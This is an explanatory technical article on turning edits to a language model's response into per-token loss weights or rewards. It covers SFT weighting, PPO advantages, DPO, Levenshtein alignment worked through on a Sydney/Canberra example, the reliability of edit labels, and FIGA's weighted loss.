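# How edits to a model's response become per-token rewards and loss weights

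## What is the difference between weighting a token's loss and rewarding a token?

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. After the model's initial training, developers improve it mainly by training it to reproduce good responses, or by scoring its responses and training it towards higher scores. Both approaches usually treat the response as a single unit. A correction is more detailed, because comparing the original response with a revision by a person or a second model shows which tokens the reviser removed, replaced or added. Several methods convert that comparison into numbers for individual tokens. Some use the numbers as weights in a loss, and others use them as rewards in reinforcement learning. Weights and rewards are easy to confuse because both end up multiplying the same quantity.

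The example throughout is a model's answer to a question about Australia's capital, and a revision of that answer. The model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney , a coastal city ." and a reviser changes this to "The capital of Australia is Canberra , an inland city ." If each word and punctuation mark is one token, both versions have eleven tokens.

### Log-probability and the loss on fixed text

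At every position the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these next-token probabilities, as *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) writes it out, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.3. Their log-probabilities are about −0.51 and −1.20.

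Supervised fine-tuning takes a fixed set of prompts and responses and adjusts the parameters to raise the log-probability of those responses. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, present it as a special case of a more general loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The number $w_t$ is a loss weight. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning sets every $w_t$ to 1, so "Canberra" counts as much as the comma after it.

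*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) works out what such a weight can do. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for each vocabulary token and converts the logits into probabilities. Training on $y_t$ moves the logits at that position in the direction $w_t(e_{y_t}-\pi_t)$, where $e_{y_t}$ is a vector with a 1 for the target token and 0 for every other, and $\pi_t$ is the vector of current probabilities. If the target "Canberra" has probability 0.3 and "Sydney" has 0.6, a weight of 1 pushes the logit for "Canberra" up by 0.7 and the logit for "Sydney" down by 0.6. A weight of 2 doubles both pushes, and a weight of 0 removes them. Only a negative weight reverses them, so that training pushes down the token that appears in the training text.

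Li and colleagues limit this result to one term of the loss. The weight on "Canberra" does not change the coefficient of any other token's log-probability, but an update for "Canberra" may well shift the probabilities of other tokens, because all positions share the same parameters.

Weighting tokens unequally can raise or lower a model's accuracy. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on 10,000 medical exam questions and averaged its accuracy over three medical benchmarks. Equal weights gave 33.37%. When they trained only on the half of the tokens to which the model being trained assigned the highest probabilities, accuracy fell to 27.32%, below the 31.40% of the model before fine-tuning. When they weighted each token by its probability under the original model, accuracy rose to 35.81%. These weights come from model predictions rather than edits, but the experiment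 shows how much the weighting rule can affect accuracy.

### One score for a whole response

Supervised fine-tuning needs a text to copy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can work from judgments instead. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number $R(x,y)$. For each pair with a preferred response $y^w$ and a less preferred one $y^l$, the reward model's loss is

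$$-\log\sigma\big(R(x,y^w)-R(x,y^l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response's score rises above the other's. It is a fairly rough instrument: the labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy.

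This one number is a sequence-level reward. Reinforcement learning for language models nevertheless proceeds token by token, so the number needs a place in the sequence. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, state the usual convention: the last token gets $R(x,y)$ and every other token gets 0. In the example the full stop would carry the entire score. (In practice it is normally a special end-of-text token.)

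Each token also carries a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty on token $y_t$ is

$$-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen reference model, normally the model as supervised fine-tuning left it, and $\beta$ a constant that sets the strength. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the probability of "Sydney" from 0.5 to 0.6, the token costs about 0.018. The purpose is to keep the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Under the usual convention, as *Back to Basics* (2024) points out, the penalty is the only non-zero reward that any token except the last receives.

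### From a score to an update: PPO and the advantage

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is the algorithm that InstructGPT used to train against these rewards ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning name for the model in training). The model samples a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO computes an adjustment for each sampled token. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, start from the standard policy-gradient estimate, which for one response amounts to

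$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The gradient is the direction in which to move the parameters to make token $y_t$ more probable. The estimated advantage, $\hat A_t$, sets how far to move and whether to make the token more or less probable. PPO's contribution is to track the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability at the time of sampling, and to remove the incentive to move that ratio outside a narrow band, for example 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, the version with this band averaged a normalised score of 0.82, against −0.39 without it.

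The advantage needs an exact definition, since the distinction between weights and rewards rests on it. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define it as the difference between two expectations: the total reward to come after this particular token, minus the total reward to come from the same position if the model simply continues as it usually does. A positive advantage marks a token that was better than the model's average choice there. Nobody knows these expectations exactly, so PPO trains a second network, the value model $V$, to predict the reward still to come after a given stretch of text $s_t$ (the prompt and the tokens so far), and estimates the advantage from it:

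$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward on token $t$, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are constants between 0 and 1 that determine how much later positions count. The sum runs forward from $t$, so a reward on any later token contributes to the advantage of token $t$.

PPO can, in principle, locate a fault from a single score per response. Suppose the value model predicts 0.2 after "The capital of Australia is" and −0.5 once "Sydney" follows. With $\gamma$ at 1 and the KL penalty left out, $\delta$ for "Sydney" is −0.7, even though the reward on that token is zero. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes the value model as the part of the procedure that assigns credit to tokens. But the value model has to learn to predict this drop from many scored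 responses, some that named Sydney and some that did not, because the score of one response does not show which token lowered it.

Other setups do not use such localisation. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026), a study of models that call software tools in several languages, describes the common practice as spreading a single reward uniformly over all tokens. In that task, only the argument values of a call determine whether the language is right, so the researchers multiplied the reward on those tokens by 1.5 or 3. This improved results with GRPO, an algorithm that judges each sampled response against others for the same prompt, but made PPO unstable. The researchers could use this rule only because they knew beforehand where a language error could occur, and no such rule exists for ordinary prose.

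### The DPO loss as a sum over tokens

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, dispenses with the separate reward model and with sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that one can express the reward through the model's own probabilities, and arrive at a loss computed directly on fixed pairs. Write the log-ratio of a single token as

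$$d_t(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The log-ratio of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, and the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t}d_t(y^w)-\beta\sum_{t}d_t(y^l)\Big)$$

Training lowers this loss by raising the first sum relative to the second. The gradient multiplies every token of the preferred response by one common positive factor and every token of the other response by the same factor with a minus sign. The factor is large when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round, but it never differs between tokens. With the example as the pair, "Sydney" and "city" in the original get the same coefficient. (On the five opening tokens, whose context is identical in both versions, the two pushes cancel.)

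DPO can still assign a sort of credit to tokens, though only implicitly. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job interview and planted two errors in it. They raised the salary offer from 38k to 250k and changed the entry-level position to a management position. They then computed $\beta d_t$ for each token with a 2.8-billion-parameter model that DPO had trained on whole summaries. The planted errors stood out, and the values of the other tokens hardly changed. This shows that whole-response labels can yield token-level information, but the evidence is only a few illustrative summaries, and the researchers call for a larger study.

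### Fixed text and sampled text

Set next to each other, the update from a weighted loss and the update from a policy gradient have the same form:

$$\sum_t w_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_t \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The two methods differ in how the coefficient is set and in where the text $y$ comes from. A loss weight is the coefficient itself, while a token reward is only one input to it, because $\hat A_t$ also depends on the rewards of later tokens and the value model's predictions.

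If "Sydney" has a loss weight of −1 and every other token has a weight of 0, training lowers the probability of "Sydney" after the five words before it, and the other tokens add nothing to the loss. If the −1 is instead a reward on "Sydney" in a response that the model has just sampled, the advantages of "is", "Australia" and the words before them also include a share of that −1, minus whatever the value model had already predicted. This is sometimes appropriate, since an early choice of words can commit a response to a later error, but at other times it penalizes words that didn't contribute to the error.

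A weight of 0 removes a token from the loss, but a token with a reward of 0 stays in training, and its advantage depends on what comes after it.

The two methods also differ in where their text comes from. A weighted loss can raise the probability of "Canberra" even if the model would almost never have produced the word, because the word is in the revised response. Reinforcement learning can reward "Canberra" only after the model has sampled it. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* therefore uses a round of supervised fine-tuning first, to make good candidates likely enough to be sampled. Wang and colleagues argue that fitting every token of fixed responses far from the model's own distribution can lead to overfitting and distort what the model already knew, whereas reinforcement learning trains on text that the model itself produces.

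Loss weights need labels only for texts that a reviser has already corrected. But token rewards have to be assigned to responses the model has just generated, which nobody has corrected, so using edits as rewards requires a way to generalise from old corrections to new text.

### What a revision adds to a score

Suppose the reward model gives the original response a score of −0.4. A wrong capital would explain that score, but so would an irrelevant remark about the coast or a dull style, so the score alone can't identify "Sydney" as the error among the eleven tokens. Comparing the response with its revision narrows the search to three tokens. An edit alignment, which matches the tokens of the two versions, labels "Sydney", "a" and "coastal" negative in the original and "Canberra", "an" and "inland" positive in the revision, and leaves the other eight tokens of each version neutral. The revision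 also supplies the correct word, which a score does not. The alignment doesn't isolate the error perfectly. "Coastal" is true of Sydney and had to go only because the city changed, and "a" became "an" only because "inland" begins with a vowel.

FIGA, a method that Guo and colleagues published in 2024, converts the edit labels into loss weights on the fixed texts. *TLCR* (2024) trains a separate model on the edit labels and uses its output to reward each token that the language model samples. Wu and colleagues train reward models on responses in which people have marked the stretches that contain an error and named the type of error. These models score new responses segment by segment, without comparing two versions.

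## How is a revision aligned with the original, and how reliable are the resulting labels?

Many different sequences of edits can turn the Sydney answer into its revision, and a program has to choose one. Faltings, Galley and colleagues (2023) note in *Interactive Text Generation* that it is always possible to delete the whole original and write the revision from scratch. That would label every token as changed, so the labels would carry no information. The usual remedy is to look for the shortest sequence of edits.

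### The Levenshtein table

In their survey of grammar correction, Naghshnejad, Joshi and Nair (2020), in *Recent Trends in the Use of Deep Learning Models*, define the Levenshtein distance between two sentences as the smallest number of single-word insertions, deletions and substitutions that change one into the other. Let $a_1,\dots,a_m$ be the tokens of the original and $b_1,\dots,b_n$ those of the revision, and let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ tokens of the original and the first $j$ of the revision. Then $D(i,0)=i$, since the only way to reach an empty text is to delete everything, $D(0,j)=j$ for the same reason in reverse, and otherwise

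$$D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}D(i-1,j)+1 & \text{delete } a_i\\ D(i,j-1)+1 & \text{insert } b_j\\ D(i-1,j-1)+[a_i\neq b_j] & \text{keep or substitute}\end{cases}$$

The bracket equals 1 if the two tokens differ and 0 if they match. Each cell depends only on the cell above it, the cell to its left and the cell diagonally above and to the left, so a program can fill the table row by row.

The first five tokens of the example are the same in both versions, which makes $D(5,5)=0$. From that cell onwards the table looks like this, with the original down the side and the revision across the top:

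| | is | Canberra | , | an | inland | city | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **is** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **Sydney** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **,** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **a** | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **coastal** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **city** | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| **.** | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

For the cell where "a" meets "an", the total is 2 + 1 from above, 2 + 1 from the left, and 1 + 1 along the diagonal because the tokens differ. The minimum is 2.

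The bottom right cell holds the distance, 3. To recover the edits, the program starts there and repeatedly steps back to the neighbour that produced the current value. The full stops match, and so does "city"/"city", so the first two steps are diagonal and the value stays at 3. They lead to "coastal"/"inland". The next diagonal step, to "a"/"an", lowers the value to 2, so "coastal"/"inland" was a substitution. The commas match, and the other two substitutions are "a"/"an" and "Sydney"/"Canberra". No other route through the table has a total of 3.

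### From the trace to edit labels

*Beyond Imitation* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives the rule, used in FIGA, for turning the trace into labels. Tokens in the original that the trace deletes or replaces are negative, tokens in the revision that it inserts or substitutes are positive, and all other tokens are neutral. A substitution therefore produces negative labels in the original and positive labels in the revision.

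Guo and colleagues took the idea of using edit distance from *Second Thoughts are Best* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which used the edits as training text. Its data paired a response that violates a moral norm with one that respects it. Liu, Jia and colleagues inferred the edits between the two by dynamic programming (the table-filling method above), wrote them out as text, such as an instruction to delete one phrase and replace another, and placed this "chain of edits" between the bad response and the good one. They then fine-tuned a language model on the whole sequence, without weighting or labelling any tokens, so that it learned to write a list of edits followed by an improved response. Fine-tuning alone tended to give harmless answers that ignored the situation. Asked to improve a sentence in which Jerry calls his friends pigs, the model wrote that Jerry tells his friends his favourite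 ice cream is chocolate. The researchers added a round of reinforcement learning to make the answers more coherent.

### Comparing position by position

Comparing the first token with the first, the second with the second, and so on is simpler than filling a table. On the Sydney pair, this gives the same labels as Levenshtein alignment because every edit replaces one token with one token. Testing only on such pairs would therefore not reveal the errors this procedure makes on others.

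If the reviser also replaces "The" with "Officially , the", the revision becomes "Officially , the capital of Australia is Canberra , an inland city .", which has thirteen tokens.

| Original token | Token at the same position in the revision | Levenshtein alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The | Officially | substitution |
| capital | , | kept |
| of | the | kept |
| Australia | capital | kept |
| is | of | kept |
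| Sydney | Australia | substitution |
| , | is | kept |
| a | Canberra | substitution |
| coastal | , | substitution |
| city | an | kept |
| . | inland | kept |

Comparing by position marks all 11 original tokens as changed, because two extra tokens at the start shift everything after them and no positions happen to match. Levenshtein alignment finds 6 edits: the three from before, a substitution for "The", and two insertions next to it. It leaves 7 of the 11 original tokens neutral.

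### Ties, token boundaries, capitals and moved text

The six edits can be chosen in three ways, because "The" can pair with "Officially", with the new comma or with "the", and the other two tokens then count as insertions. All three give the same labels.

Two alignments can have the same edit distance but label tokens differently. In the appendix of *Second Thoughts are Best*, one chain of edits written by the trained model turns "But I don't like minty toothpaste." into "But minty toothpaste tastes good." It deletes "I do" and replaces "n't like minty toothpaste" with "minty toothpaste tastes good". If "do" and "n't" are separate tokens, that takes two deletions and four substitutions, or six edits in total. Deleting "I do n't like", keeping "minty toothpaste" and adding "tastes good" also takes six. The printed chain would make "minty toothpaste" negative in the original and positive in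 the revision, while the alternative would leave it neutral in both. The choice between them depends on which neighbouring cell the program checks first when it traces back through the distance table.

If a reviser cuts "a very very dry city" to "a very dry city", the alignment can mark either "very" as deleted, and the choice affects training. A negative label on the second "very" lowers the probability of "very" after "a very", which is the actual mistake. A negative label on the first lowers the probability of "very" after "a", even though the revision keeps "very" there.

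Language models also use a tokenizer, a program that splits many words into pieces. Suppose it splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra" but leaves "Sydney" whole. One substitution becomes a substitution plus an insertion, and the distance rises from 3 to 4. Splitting can also move the boundary of an edit into the middle of a word, as it does with "don't" above. One could align whole words and give each piece its word's label, or align the pieces directly, so that a piece shared by the wrong and right words stays neutral. If "coastal" changes to "coastline" and both contain the piece "coast", the two methods label that piece differently. *Levenshtein Training for Word-level Quality Estimation* (Ding et al., 2021) introduces heuristics for building labels that fit subword tokens, to handle the same mismatch in translation.

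Capitalization causes a smaller discrepancy. "The" became "the" only because it no longer opens the sentence. Lower-casing both texts before comparing them reduces the edit count from 6 to 5 and makes "The" neutral, which is sensible here, but it would also hide a correction of "us" to "US".

Moved text is the most awkward case because the recurrence has no move operation. Suppose the original is the correct sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra ." and a reviser who dislikes the word order changes it to "Canberra is the capital of Australia ." The shortest list has five edits: insert "Canberra" and "is" at the front, substitute "the" for "The", and delete "is" and "Canberra" at the end. "Canberra" is therefore labelled positive in the revision and negative in the original. A method that penalises negative tokens would train the model away from writing "Canberra" after "The capital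 of Australia is", even though it is the right answer there.

### Other aligners

Giving all edits the same cost is only a convention. Liu and colleagues raised the cost of adding a word from 1 to 3 and obtained a different chain of edits for the same pair, which they used as extra training data. This freedom is a problem for labels because the choice of costs can change which words are labeled as changed. When additions cost 3, the five edits of the reordered Canberra sentence cost 9, while substituting every word costs only 6. The lowest-cost alignment then labels all six words as changed, including "capital of Australia".

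Research on grammar correction has gone furthest in making the alignment costs reflect linguistic similarity. A survey by Naghshnejad and colleagues gives the example of "only can" corrected to "can only". Plain Levenshtein alignment needs two edits, either deleting and reinserting "only" or substituting both words. Damerau–Levenshtein distance counts a swap of two neighbouring words as one edit. An alignment method proposed by Felice and colleagues in 2016 also allows swaps of longer stretches, and it bases the cost of each substitution on how far the two words differ in dictionary form, part of speech and spelling. In the survey's example of a learner's sentence, this method matches "wide spread" to "widespread" at a cost of about 0.1 and "companys" to "companies" at about 0.2, and the whole sentence costs about 4.6. The survey gives 8 for plain Levenshtein alignment, but the alignment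 it prints fails to match the two full stops, and the true minimum is 7. ERRANT, which a 2019 shared task on grammar correction used to align and label sentence pairs, builds on the method of Felice and colleagues.

An alignment of this kind pairs words more sensibly and settles many ties, but it improves the labels less than one might expect, because the labelling rule records only that something changed. Substituting "an" for "A" would carry a small penalty but would still be labelled as a change. To benefit, a training method would have to include the penalty in the label, so that "a" counts for less than "Sydney".

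Faltings and colleagues instead align words by meaning, using each word's representation in BERT, a language model that computes a vector for each word in its context. They report that these alignments tend to look more natural. They used the alignments to simulate a user who corrects a draft a few words at a time and to work out the edits that their editing model learned to predict, but not to label tokens as good or bad.

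At the other extreme, one can ignore order and mark a token of the revision as new only if it appears nowhere in the original. Guo and colleagues tried this "bag of words" rule within FIGA. Its advantage is that a moved word no longer counts as changed, but the new comma after "Officially" does not count either, because the original already contains a comma. With penalties on negative tokens switched off for both models, the model trained with Levenshtein labels averaged 34.2 over seven measures and the bag-of-words model averaged 32.7. Most of that gap comes from one benchmark, TruthfulQA (37.0 against 29.3), which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions. The result therefore favours Levenshtein alignment but does not show that it is better in general.

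A line diff, the standard tool programmers use to compare versions, treats each line as one unit and reports changes as deleted and added lines. If one variable name changes, the whole line appears as both deleted and added. That works for code review but is too coarse for token labels. The Sydney answer fits on one line, so a line diff would mark all eleven tokens in both versions. Running a token alignment inside the changed lines solves this problem.

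### Changed tokens that were not wrong

Even a perfect alignment only records what the reviser changed. Of the three negative tokens in the Sydney answer, only "Sydney" is an error, and "a" and "coastal" merely had to follow the change of city. If training penalises "a", the model becomes less likely to write it after "The capital of Australia is Sydney ,", for no good reason. (Guo and colleagues apply a further filter before they penalise a negative token.)

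A paraphrase produces labels even when the original text has no error. If the reviser changes "a coastal city" to "a seaside city", the alignment marks "coastal" negative and "seaside" positive, just as it would for a factual mistake.

Omissions cause the opposite problem, because they leave no negative labels on the original. Suppose the model answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra ." and the reviser adds ", an inland city" before the full stop. The revision has four positive tokens, but every token of the original is neutral. A method that learns only from labels on the original therefore learns nothing from this correction.

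Translation researchers met this problem early and gave the gaps between words their own tags. *MLQE-PE* (2020), a dataset of machine translations with human corrections, tags a word OK if the correction keeps it and BAD if the correction deletes or replaces it. A gap is BAD if the correction inserts a word there. *OpenKiwi* (2019), a software package for predicting such tags, also predicts tags for the source sentence, which mark the words that the translation omitted or got wrong. An editor still can't tell from a BAD tag alone what to change. *Extending Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Assistance* (2022) gives an example in which one BAD source word requires a replacement and another requires an insertion, and an editor has to read both sentences to know which is which. *Computer Assisted Translation with Neural Quality Estimation and Automatic Post-Editing* (2020) replaces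 the two tags with four: kept, erroneous, redundant and missing.

These remedies only partly apply here. A question about Australia does not list the things its answer must mention, so source tags have no counterpart. A loss also applies to tokens rather than to the gaps between them. In a model that writes from left to right, the closest equivalent of a BAD gap is the token after it. In the Canberra answer, that token is the full stop, which the model wrote when it should have continued.

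### Labels from edits against direct human judgment

Machine translation also supplies the best evidence on how often such labels are wrong. Annual competitions have long included word-level quality estimation, the task of predicting OK and BAD tags without seeing a correction. Ding and colleagues describe how the reference tags were made. People corrected the output, and a Translation Error Rate (TER) tool aligned the output with the correction. The tool looks for a minimal set of edits, so its tags closely resemble edit labels. *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (2021) contrasts this method with having experts mark the errors directly.

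In *Rethinking the Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation from Human Judgement*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2023) collected human error labels for text that already had tags from the TER tool. They hired eleven translation graduates to annotate the English–German and English–Chinese portions of *MLQE-PE*. The annotators saw the source and the machine translation but not the correction. They were asked to mark whatever distorted the meaning or broke the grammar, and to leave synonyms and punctuation alone. Two people annotated each sentence. If they disagreed, the sentence went to another two people, until a pair agreed.

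| | English–German, TER tool | English–German, human | English–Chinese, TER tool | English–Chinese, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words tagged BAD (training set) | 28.15% | 9.62% | 54.33% | 16.62% |
| Gaps tagged BAD (training set) | 4.59% | 0.54% | 8.04% | 0.27% |
| Sentences with no BAD word (of 1,000 in the validation set) | 78 | 468 | 5 | 499 |

The tool tagged about three times as many words as the annotators did. Even if it had tagged every word they marked, only 34% of its BAD tags in German and 31% in Chinese would match their marks. The last row is perhaps more informative. The annotators found no error in nearly half of the sentences, but the tool reported at least one in over 90% of the German sentences and in all but five of the Chinese.

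Yang and colleagues trace the gap to two causes. First, correctors swap in synonyms and reorder phrases to polish a sentence, and exact matching counts these changes as errors. In one example, the corrector moved "I am very happy" from the start of a Chinese sentence to the end, and those words were tagged BAD although their meaning had not changed. Second, when a whole clause is wrong, a person marks all of it, but a minimal alignment tags some of its words OK because they also occur in the correction, so neutral labels can be wrong too. When "impaled on hooks" was translated as "bumped on the hook", the annotators marked the whole clause, but the tool marked only scattered parts of it.

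Part of the difference comes from differing definitions. Yang and colleagues told their annotators to ignore synonyms, whereas the TER tags count replaced synonyms because they were meant to measure how much work a correction takes. In these translations, correctors changed about three times as many words as were wrong, so a changed word can't be assumed to be an error. The figures do not show that the tool aligned the words badly.

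A model trained to predict one kind of label may predict another kind poorly. Yang and colleagues trained a tagger on the English–Chinese TER tags and scored it with the Matthews correlation, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. It scored 46.81 against other TER tags but 22.49 against human judgment. A tagger trained on the human labels scored 45.76 against human judgment. A reward model trained on edit labels would probably behave similarly, so good scores on new edit labels would not establish that it can find errors.

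The same researchers tried to repair the labels automatically. Their simpler method replaces each BAD stretch of the translation with its counterpart from the correction and measures how much the perplexity changes. Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability. If it barely changes, the method retags the stretch OK. The researchers pre-trained a tagger on the repaired labels, then trained it on human labels. The repair improved its scores slightly. The tagger scored 26.29 for German and 38.56 for Chinese without pre-training, 24.82 and 39.09 with pre-training on unrepaired labels, and 27.54 and 40.35 with pre-training on labels repaired by the perplexity method. A more elaborate repair method, which judges whole grammatical phrases, raised the scores to 27.67 and 41.33.

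It also makes mistakes that matter for the Sydney case. In the paper's example, the method leaves "asked" tagged BAD because the correction has "invited", although the annotators had accepted "asked". "A" would probably stay tagged BAD too, since putting "an" before "coastal" is ungrammatical and raises the perplexity sharply. But replacing one Australian city with another may change the perplexity very little, and the method would then remove the BAD tag from the only token that was actually wrong. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their perplexity scores are sometimes not sensitive enough.

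### One revision among many

Labels from a single revision can also be wrong because they treat one reviser's choices as the only possible ones. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had professional translators correct the same machine translations into Italian or Dutch, some with suspected errors highlighted and some without. The Italian translators changed about 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them, while the Dutch translators changed 14% without highlights and 9% to 11% with them. Each figure comes from only three translators, so individual habits may explain some of the difference, but how much of a text gets marked as wrong clearly depends on who corrects it and how the task is presented to them.

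Translators also disagree about where the errors are. In a follow-up on this data, *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared the edits of six translators who had worked on the same texts. They scored the overlap with F1, which is 1 if two people edit exactly the same words. The average was 0.41, and random marking would have scored 0.27.

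One way to make the labels more reliable is to collect several revisions and keep only the edits they share. For one set of highlights, *QE4PE* counted a span as a minor error if two of three translators had edited it and as a major error if all three had. In the Sydney answer, this would probably keep the label on "Sydney", which any competent reviser would change, and drop the label on a word that only one reviser found clumsy. It might still mark "a" as an error, because every reviser who wrote "an inland city" would have changed that too. Using three revisers also triples the number of revisions to collect.

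These figures may not fully apply to chat responses. A source sentence fixes what a translation should mean, but a question usually has many good answers, so a reviser has more room to rephrase what was already fine. Instructions can limit this rephrasing. Guo and colleagues told ChatGPT to change the original responses as little as possible, and its revisions were on average 39.38 edits away from the original, about half the 75.69 for the reference answers in their data. However, this count does not separate the edits that fixed an error from those that didn't.

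## How can edits set the weight of each token in the training loss?

FIGA, the method of Guo and colleagues, replaces each edit label with a fixed number that multiplies the token's log-probability. It combines a procedure for collecting original responses and minimal revisions of them with a loss that has three constants.

### Collecting the pairs

Guo and colleagues started from five public collections of prompts, each prompt paired with a good reference answer. Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers built from Meta's LLaMA, wrote an original response to each prompt. A publicly available reward model then scored both answers. The researchers kept a prompt only if the original scored below 1, the reference scored above 3, and the gap between them was more than 3.5. The gap test removes some prompts that pass the other two, such as one with scores of 0.9 and 3.2.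 These filters concentrate the data on prompts that the model handles badly and that have a clearly better answer.

OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo revised each original in two steps. It first compared the original with the reference answer and chose the original's main weakness: inaccuracy, missing detail, poor structure, or something else such as harmful content. It then corrected the original using a prompt written for that weakness. The prompt for inaccurate answers instructs the model to take the accurate content from the reference, keep the original's structure and keep the edit distance as low as possible. The prompt for missing detail also forbids any content that appears in neither text. The reviser does not have to know Australia's capital, because it can take the name "Canberra" and the word "inland" from a long reference paragraph about the city and leave the rest.

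This produced 17,333 items, each with a prompt, an original and a revision, for an estimated $21 in fees. The mean reward was −1.07 for the originals, 1.78 for the revisions and 3.94 for the reference answers. The revisions closed 57% of the gap in reward at about half the reference answers' edit distance from the originals, so they gained about as much per edit as the reference answers did. The comparison slightly favors the reference answers, because the filter had selected them for high scores and the revisions went through no similar selection. The revisions are better than the originals and still close to what Alpaca-7B would write.

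### Three weights and a two-part loss

Write $\hat y$ for the original response and $\tilde y$ for the revised one. FIGA assigns the weights

$$\tilde w_t=\begin{cases}\alpha & \tilde y_t\text{ positive}\\ \gamma & \tilde y_t\text{ neutral}\end{cases}\qquad \hat w_t=\begin{cases}\beta & \hat y_t\text{ negative}\\ 0 & \hat y_t\text{ neutral}\end{cases}$$

and minimises

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_t \tilde w_t\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_t\mid x,\tilde y_{<t})+\sum_t \hat w_t\log\pi_\theta(\hat y_t\mid x,\hat y_{<t})$$

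The first sum raises the probability of the tokens the reviser added, and the second, which has the opposite sign, lowers the probability of the tokens the reviser removed. Guo and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.5. They set γ to 0 after finding that values above 0 lowered the scores. In the notation of the general weighted loss, a positive token has a weight of 1 and a negative token a weight of −0.5.

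For the Sydney pair, the first sum contains "Canberra", "an" and "inland", and the second contains "Sydney", "a" and "coastal". The eight neutral tokens in each version add nothing to the loss but still serve as context, since the model computes the probability of "inland" given "The capital of Australia is Canberra , an".

### Why the penalty needs a filter

The first sum, with its minus sign, can't fall below zero, which it reaches when the model gives every positive token a probability of 1. The penalty has no lower limit. For "Sydney" it equals half the logarithm of the token's probability, which is −0.18 at a probability of 0.7, −2.3 at 0.01 and −6.9 at one in a million. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by making a penalized token less likely, long after the model has stopped writing it.

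The penalty also gets stronger as the penalised token becomes less likely, when it should get weaker. With a weight of −0.5, each update pushes the token's logit down in proportion to $0.5(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.15 when "Sydney" has a probability of 0.7 and almost 0.5 when it has a probability of 0.01. Because all positions share the same parameters, these large pushes on tokens the model would hardly ever write can disturb everything else it does.

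FIGA penalises a negative token only if its negative log-likelihood, $-\log p$, is below 0.6, so its probability must be above about 0.55. Guo and colleagues use this filter because training on negative examples tends to be unstable. They also argue that it makes sense to penalise the bad tokens that a model is fairly confident of writing. A token that passes the filter gets a push of at most 0.23.

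Suppose the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.7, "a" 0.9 and "coastal" 0.3.

| Negative token | Probability | Negative log-likelihood | Penalised? | Downward push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.7 | 0.36 | yes | 0.15 |
| a | 0.9 | 0.11 | yes | 0.05 |
| coastal | 0.3 | 1.20 | no | 0 (0.35 without the filter) |

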